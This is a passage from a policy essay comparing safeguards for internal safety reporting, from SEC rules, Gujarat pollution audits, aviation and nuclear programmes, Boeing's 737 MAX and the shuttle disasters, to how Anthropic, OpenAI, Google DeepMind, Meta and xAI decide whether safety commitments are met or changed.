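There is little evidence that the model improves decisions. Many banks used it before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had given them a false sense of security, because it blurred responsibility and left risk and compliance staff without the status to challenge the people bringing in revenue. Any company can adopt the model or a reporting line to the board without legislation, which helps explain why both are common.

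### Making the report a duty

After Enron's collapse, Congress told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules of conduct for lawyers who represent listed companies before it. The resulting rule, 17 CFR Part 205, requires what lawyers call reporting "up the ladder". A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a serious breach of securities law, or a similar violation, must tell the chief legal officer, who must look into it and, unless satisfied that there is no violation, get the company to respond. If the lawyer does not receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must take the matter to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

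A duty to report changes how colleagues see a report, because a lawyer they call a troublemaker can point to the rule. It also makes deciding whether to speak less agonising. An AI developer could similarly require an evaluator to send any result above a threshold to the board within a fixed number of days, whether or not her manager agreed with it.

The SEC's rule has several gaps. The duty arises only when the evidence is credible and it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. A lawyer who has worked closely with the executives may sincerely believe that the evidence falls short, for the reasons Moore and colleagues described among auditors. A junior lawyer fulfils the duty by telling a supervising lawyer, and reporting normally ends at the board. The rule permits lawyers to go to the SEC in some cases, such as to prevent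 a violation that would seriously harm investors, but does not require it. The SEC proposed that lawyers should withdraw and notify it if the board ignored their warnings, but never adopted the proposal.

The SEC has seldom enforced the rule, and there is little evidence that it prevents fraud. The rule also leaves lawyers open to dismissal. In 2013 Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, told the audit committee that he suspected bribery in China. Outside lawyers hired by the company found no evidence of it, and Bio-Rad dismissed him a few months after his report, citing his conduct and performance. In 2017 a jury found that the company had retaliated and awarded him millions of dollars, but he did not get his job back. In 2019 an appeals court overturned the federal part of the verdict but upheld the part based on California law.

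### Changing who pays

The strongest evidence on any of these designs comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996 the state required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid them. Some audits cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up the figures.

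Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half under a new system for 2009 and 2010, leaving the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
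- They paid auditors from a central pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost of the work with a small margin. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that this might happen, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same.

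The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings (a measure of how much they varied), and averaging the results. An auditor whose readings all matched would score zero. Averaging matters because pollution changes from day to day and the typical repeat visit came ten days after the audit, so a single mismatch proves little. An auditor whose readings are nearly always lower, however, is probably understating pollution on purpose.

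Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often by a small margin unlikely to attract attention. For particulates, auditors reported violations at 7% of plants when the true figure was 59%, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new one, so the difference can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme.

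Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that the economists belong to, gives the fall as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed behaviour where the board was likely to act on them. The board used its harshest penalties, such as closure warnings and cutting off electricity, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

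Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each part contributed, because they introduced the first three together. They had good reasons to think the parts depended on one another. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if someone else paid, and without checks an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect, though that comparison was not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and checkers might have learned to collude over a longer one. The new system did not persuade more plants to take part, and about three in ten filed no report in either year, despite the threat of closure.

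In the Gujarat experiment, better incentives led the same firms to report much more honestly, which bears on the earlier question of whether auditors can stay impartial towards a client. But many of those auditors had probably been faking simple measurements, so the experiment is weaker evidence about someone who sincerely misreads an ambiguous test.

An AI developer could adopt part of this design on its own. It could draw evaluators for each model at random from a larger group, keep their pay independent of launches, and have a second team repeat some tests without warning, including tests whose results the developer liked. The second team would need the same access to the model and would have to repeat enough tests to distinguish bias from noise. A central pool is harder to set up, because several developers would have to agree to pay into it or a government would have to make them.

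In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose, and plants now pay a fixed price. India's national rules of 2025 are less clear. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment and a ban on auditing former consultancy clients. But Mongabay India reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and that the government has left payment to later guidelines. Nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards, which must act on the audits, were vacant in March 2025.

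### Making it safe to report

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and told their company, but the warning never reached TWA. The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports.

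Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts remove identifying details from each report before adding it to a public database, and they warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also gives people a selfish reason to report. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will normally waive the fine or suspension for someone who broke the rule inadvertently, has had no violation in the past five years and sent NASA a report within ten days.

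NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people clearly trust it. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because aircraft, training and traffic control improved over the same decades. And since reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how often a hazard occurs. NASA also cannot order an airline to fix anything.

Confidentiality would protect an AI evaluator less well than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but perhaps five people know the result of one test on an unreleased model, so a manager could guess who reported it. The FAA's promise also covers only its own penalties and does not bind employers. Many airlines have therefore joined a second programme, in which the company also agrees not to discipline people over the reports it accepts, and a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the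 union reviews each report. Without a new law, AI developers could set up a neutral body to receive reports, but only a government can promise immunity from its own penalties.

Nuclear regulation relies more on deterring employers from retaliating. Under 10 CFR 50.7, operators of American nuclear plants and their contractors may not discriminate against employees who take a safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or to their employer, or who refuse to break the rules. The NRC can fine the operator or suspend its licence, and the employee can separately ask the Department of Labor for reinstatement and back pay. The rule also bans contract terms that discourage people from going to the NRC. Most plants also have an employee concerns programme, which lets staff raise problems outside their chain of command. The NRC encourages these programmes but does not generally require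 them.

The Millstone plant in Connecticut shows how much power a licence gives the regulator. George Galatis, an engineer there, had objected for years to its handling of spent fuel, and other employees complained of retaliation. In 1996, with all three reactors shut down, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owner to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent group to oversee it. Two reactors restarted, in 1998 and 1999, after the owner had satisfied the NRC on both the engineering and its handling of employees' concerns. Tying restart to both gave the owner a strong reason to treat its critics better, because it lost money every day the reactors were idle.

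Few cases end in a fine. The NRC has to establish why a manager acted against an employee, and the manager can usually give another reason, such as a reorganisation or a poor appraisal. Investigations are slow, and the employee may have left long before the NRC issues a fine. An internal concerns programme on its own depends on the goodwill of the managers it is supposed to check.

### A profession that supports its members

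If a profession binds all its members to the same rule, an employer gains less by replacing a member who refuses to break it. A professional association can also investigate a dispute, pay for lawyers or attract publicity. The American Nurses Association publicly supported a Navy nurse who refused in 2014 to force-feed hunger strikers at Guantánamo Bay. The Navy began proceedings that could have ended his career, but dropped them the following year.

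A professional body can help employees even if membership is voluntary. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California dismissed three engineers who had warned board members about its automatic train controls. Later that year a fault in the controls caused a train to run off the end of the line. When the engineers sued, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers told the court that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public. The engineers settled before trial for a modest sum, so the court never ruled on the argument, and none of them got his job back.

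Law has far stronger professional bodies than engineering, but they could not protect Sally Yates. As acting Attorney General in 2017, she told Justice Department lawyers to stop defending President Trump's ban on travel from seven Muslim-majority countries, and he dismissed her. Breakey and Sampford assume she had in mind the bar's rule against frivolous arguments. That rule could give her a principled reason to refuse, but it could not stop a president from appointing someone who read the law differently. Breakey and Sampford also warn that large employers may take over tasks that once belonged to professional bodies, including training, self-regulation and fostering a sense of identity. Staff who learned their standards from their employer have less basis for refusing its instructions.

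AI safety staff could found an association with a professional code and a legal fund without waiting for legislation. But developers could still hire non-members unless governments required a licence to run certain tests, and the field would first need to agree on what a competent test is.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it changes | Strength of evidence | What it needs in order to work | Law or company? |
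|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected officer, as in data protection | Who can instruct or punish the employee | Moderate on how organisations apply it, weak on results: surveys and court cases | Own budget, no role in the decisions under review, an outside enforcer | Company can write it into contracts; fines need a law |
| Compliance officer reporting to the board | Who hears the concern | Weak to moderate: interviews, and a fall in complaints with no clear cause | Real influence and a board willing to act | Company alone; a legal mandate strengthens it |
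| Three lines model | Who checks the checkers | Weak: wide use, but serious failures at banks | Expert auditors with enough status to challenge managers | Company alone |
| Duty to report up the ladder | Whether reporting is a choice | Weak: little enforcement | A clear trigger, a penalty for silence and protection from dismissal | Company can impose the duty; outside penalties need a law or a profession |
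| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | Who chooses, pays and verifies the inspector | Strong for pollution audits over two years: a randomised experiment | All the parts together, repeatable measurements and someone to act on results | Company can do part; a compulsory shared pool needs a law |
| Confidential reports to a neutral body, as in aviation | Whether a report exposes the person who makes it | Strong on use, weak on accidents prevented | Many possible reporters and a trusted recipient | Companies can set it up; immunity from official penalties needs the government |
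| Ban on retaliation with a concerns programme, as in nuclear power | What retaliation costs the employer | Moderate: individual cases such as Millstone | A regulator that can prove retaliation and threaten the licence | The ban needs a law; company can run the programme alone |
| Professional body | Who supports the employee and how easily the employer can replace them | Weak: a few cases with mixed outcomes | Agreed standards, money and members who are hard to replace | Staff can found it; a licence needs a law |

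## Why did safety oversight by company employees fail at Boeing and NASA?

At Boeing and in the space shuttle programme, the employees who saw a danger worked for people who had a schedule to meet, and their concerns did not reach anyone who could have acted on them. Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator raised their doubts with colleagues but not with the regulator. Engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the shuttle Challenger, and their managers overruled them.

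### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before an American company can sell it. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own engineers, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries do the same, because the people who work on a system usually understand it best. The safety record gave little reason to worry, with only one passenger death on American airlines from 2010 to 2018.

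*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how delegation worked on one aircraft. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its conclusions about motive therefore deserve some caution, but its account of events relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and test records.

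Under the older form of delegation, the FAA appointed engineers individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005 and fully in place by 2009, the FAA authorised the company, and the company chose the engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, whom it paid and supervised. Their questions to the FAA went through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to limit the number of enquiries reaching the agency's specialists. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

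The FAA had intended to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and examine new or critical ones itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft received its certificate, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, including work on the safety documents for a new system called MCAS.

### Where the warnings stopped

MCAS was software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, to compensate for the effect of larger engines on its handling. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

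Some of Boeing's representatives had known about parts of the problem for years:

| Year | What representatives knew or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | The committee found no evidence that he told the FAA |
| 2015 | One asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and Boeing kept the design |
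| 2015–2018 | Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic" | None told the FAA, and no rule required them to |
| 2016 | One asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing found no breach of a requirement and made minor changes |
| 2017 | One knew that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the new aircraft | He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing went on delivering them |

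Boeing disputes the first of these. Its lawyer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in 2020 that the people at the 2013 meeting had agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record limited the name to internal use.

A representative raised an objection in only two of the five cases, and both times colleagues had an answer ready. Nobody appears to have ordered either representative to keep quiet. Both raised the matter inside the company, as a conscientious employee should, and it went no further. The committee conceded that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. A representative's formal task was to check that a design complied with the regulations, so a representative could easily leave out a danger that didn't violate one.

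In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and might have asked questions if they had. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

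### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 representatives took part, and 39% of those who responded had perceived such pressure. Four fifths of that group had perceived it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, representatives blamed workload, schedules and confusion from holding two roles.

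About a third of Boeing's representatives answered the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the others had felt any, roughly 200 people had, or about one representative in seven. The survey doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure, but many of them could still have been afraid to use it. His chief engineer added that Boeing trained managers in how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited the company's response.

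Boeing's incentives for managers favoured speed. Senior officials on the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options after the plane's first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. He was one of the two managers who approved the MCAS redesign that year.

### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 made it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with these employees, now called unit members, in their work for the FAA. Offenders face a civil penalty (CounselStack, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*). The law defines interference as either "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would think were meant to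 influence a unit member improperly, or giving unit members additional duties that conflict with their work for the FAA (FindLaw, same title).

The second part addresses the confusion of roles that representatives complained about in 2016. The first part would probably not apply to a manager who politely reminds a unit member of a delivery date, or a colleague who sincerely explains why a concern is misplaced. Unit members must also report interference first to an office at their own company, which investigates and passes the report to the FAA.

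Congress also required a review by outside experts, who interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, found that Boeing had reorganised the management of unit members, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them.

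The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA accepted them all and agreed to track their completion, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly for interference. It alleged that an employee had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged violations ran from September 2023 to February 2024, more than two years after the ban on such interference became law.

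### The night before Challenger's launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. Freezing weather was forecast, and rubber seals a gap more slowly when cold. More hot gas had leaked past a seal on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), than on any other. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

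NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center objected. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He also had a technical reason to doubt the link with cold, because gas had leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. The engineers had compared only flights with damaged seals, and nobody plotted the undamaged flights that night. William Rogers's presidential commission on the accident later did, and found that all four launches at 65°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 in warmer weather.

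Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, then stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then voted to launch and did not poll the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that it now supported the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew.

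Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives. He gave the Rogers Commission his memos and contradicted his managers' account. He said Thiokol then cut him off from NASA and from the joint's redesign. His colleague Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign the launch recommendation, also testified and lost his position. Thiokol put McDonald in charge of the redesign after Rogers and members of Congress protested. Boisjoly took extended sick leave and left the company. He sued, and a judge dismissed the case in 1988. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics.

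### Did anyone knowingly break a rule?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the launch had followed NASA's rules and that the mistake had grown over years. She had expected to find misconduct, in line with the usual view that managers under commercial pressure overrode engineers who knew better.

The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers at Thiokol and Marshall studied the damage, calculated that the seal had a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable. Later flights returned with more damage, and the engineers widened the range they accepted to include it. Each safe return seemed to confirm their previous judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It resembles the auditors'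 slide described earlier, except that the engineers and managers reviewed the damage openly before each flight. The waivers they used were standard procedure, although they later looked like evasions.

By her account, Marshall's managers held Thiokol to their usual standard the night before the launch. They expected numbers, and Boisjoly had admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern. Many of the engineers also accepted that when specialists disagreed, managers should decide.

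Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the half-hour in which managers voted. Lund had agreed with his engineers, and he changed his mind without seeing new data, after his superior asked him to think in a different role. Still, the two explanations fit together fairly well. Years of accepting damaged seals had made the engineers' case look weak, which gave the managers a respectable reason to do what their customer wanted. Vaughan's account is more worrying for anyone designing safeguards, because a ban on threats and retaliation does little when people sincerely believe that the risk is normal.

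### NASA's separate technical authority

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and NASA had begun treating it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work, blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and waivers, be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

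NASA replaced its first version in 2006 with the arrangement it still uses. Each programme has engineering, safety and medical officers with their own line of command and a budget that the programme manager does not control. The manager needs an officer's agreement to depart from a technical requirement that the officer is responsible for. If the manager and an officer disagree about a risk, either can appeal to more senior officials, and ultimately to NASA's administrator. The officers mostly work at the same NASA centres as the programmes they check, so they are less separate than the board wanted.

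An early test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned a part of the tank that might shed foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to their objections and decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right, but this time the person who decided to accept the risk knew who objected and why.

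There is little evidence that the authority made flights safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two in three chance of 22 safe flights without any reform. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated the first version of the authority in *Risk Analysis of the NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005). In some runs it kept risk low for years, but in others it gradually lost credibility and influence, and risk rose again.

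### Careers, proof and access

Boeing could reward or punish its representatives directly, but at Thiokol the whole company was under pressure. NASA was a major customer and was negotiating a new booster contract with Thiokol. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate NASA. Giving Boisjoly a separate boss would therefore have helped only if that boss could risk displeasing NASA.

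Public employment didn't solve the problem either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers overruled agency specialists on lightning protection for Boeing's 787 and on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in 2020, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would go unaddressed, though 69% felt comfortable raising them. Only a quarter of the staff replied.

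In all three disasters, the burden of proof shifted in much the same way to the people who raised safety concerns. A manufacturer or launch team ought to show that its vehicle is safe, but Boisjoly testified that on the night of the call, Thiokol's engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. The Columbia board described the position of the engineers who wanted images of the wing in almost the same terms. At Boeing, the representative who asked about repeated activation was told there was "No real requirement violation", so he was left to find one himself.

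The officials with the final say on launching Challenger, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, never heard that Thiokol had first advised against it, because Marshall's managers considered the matter settled at their own level. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that Moore and Aldrich would have launched had they known all the facts.

Taking a concern to senior leaders doesn't guarantee a hearing, though. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, asked the head of the programme in 2018 to pause production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work over safety problems like these, the programme head replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, spoke to company lawyers and, in February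 2019, wrote to every member of the board, none of whom replied. The second crash came less than three weeks later. The committee found no evidence that factory faults had contributed to either accident. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and added quality checks, but confirmed that it had not slowed production when Pierson first raised them.

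## Who inside an AI developer decides whether a safety commitment is met or changed?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, safety staff advise on whether a model is safe enough to release, and the chief executive, alone or with one other executive, has the final say. Both companies' boards can intervene. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about who decides. Executives can also propose changes to the commitments, so those who want to release a model may be able to change a commitment that would block the release.

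### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, two executives decide whether the company's assessment of its models is adequate and whether training or release can go ahead. They are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is charged with carrying out the policy. The policy centres on this assessment, called the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists assess the models and write a draft. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some outsiders for comments. Both executives receive the draft and the comments before they decide.

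The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, receive the chief executive's decision along with the report and the internal comments. If the evaluator from the earlier sections put her objection in writing as part of those comments, it should reach the directors, though only after the chief executive had decided. By contrast, the officials who launched Challenger never learned that engineers had advised against it.

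The one exception applies if Anthropic argues that its models add little to dangers that rivals' models already create, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is a sensible place for a check, because a company in a hurry will find the argument attractive. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and the officer decides how to interpret the policy.

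The officer approves individual launches on the basis of the company's risk assessments. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, though it publishes a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. An evaluator who got a bad result ten days before a launch would therefore need to tell the officer rather than wait for the next Risk Report.

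The officer has a lot of power for one person. The officer approves launches, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees the resources for carrying it out and is one of the people who receive reports of breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The current policy does not stop the officer from also running research or products. A senior scientist understands the models and has influence with the chief executive, which many compliance officers lack. But under the test that European courts apply to data protection officers, someone who helped decide how to build a model could not also check it.

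Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust has no veto over an ordinary launch, but it can influence the company through the directors it elects.

### OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In the April 2025 version, "leadership" means chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates.

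OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The company's advisory group can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections. Its members are senior enough to be listened to, but they work for the executive who can reject their advice.

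The board committee looks more independent. When OpenAI made it a board oversight committee in 2024, its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters reported in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee has authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it.

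That power is strong on paper, but the committee learns about safety tests from briefings by company leaders, so it may not hear about a disagreement that those leaders consider settled. Directors may also hesitate to confront a chief executive whom the staff support, especially after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

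In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind left approval to "appropriate" corporate bodies and gave three internal councils as examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led one council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired another. Both had research or business duties alongside their safety role. For a general release, one of these bodies had to accept a safety case, a written argument that the company had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework did not explain what would happen if the councils disagreed.

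Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk, with other specialists as needed. A leadership team would then approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta considered a model dangerous enough to stop development only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A rival's release could therefore lower the risk rating of Meta's model even if the model had not changed.

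In August 2025 xAI published a Risk Management Framework with unusually exact thresholds. Its models had to lie less than half the time on a published honesty test and answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. Anyone with access to the tests can check these figures, although a model that lies 49% of the time would meet the honesty threshold. The company planned to name a "risk owner" for each type of danger but did not say who would approve a launch or who could overrule that person.

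| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Other duties of those who decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialists who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the Trust must also approve some reports | Chief executive runs the business; officer may hold another post |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Runs the business |
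| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal councils | Not set out | Some council heads run research or operations |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not set out | Not set out |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not set out | Not set out | Not set out | Not set out |

### A threshold that nobody could measure exactly

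Who decides matters most when the evidence is close to a threshold, as it was at Anthropic in 2026. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Double the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

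In its July revision, Anthropic specified that this threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it enough that the overall rate stays level or falls. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement.

The August Risk Report then put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

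On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment that concluded Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amended filing for its share sale, it told potential investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about a trend.

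Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A cautious evaluator and an executive in a hurry could honestly defend different answers, and the officer and the chief executive would choose between them. Anthropic did eventually declare the threshold met, which counts in its favour. But it made the declaration in a document for investors, where the law punishes misleading statements, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic has also withheld some of its forecasts, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

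### How the text changes

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list what has changed. OpenAI uses much the same process for amendments as for launches, in which the advisory group reviews a change and leadership decides.

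Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger. Some later changes were responses to small lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. The extension may well have improved the tests, but Anthropic granted it to itself after missing the deadline.

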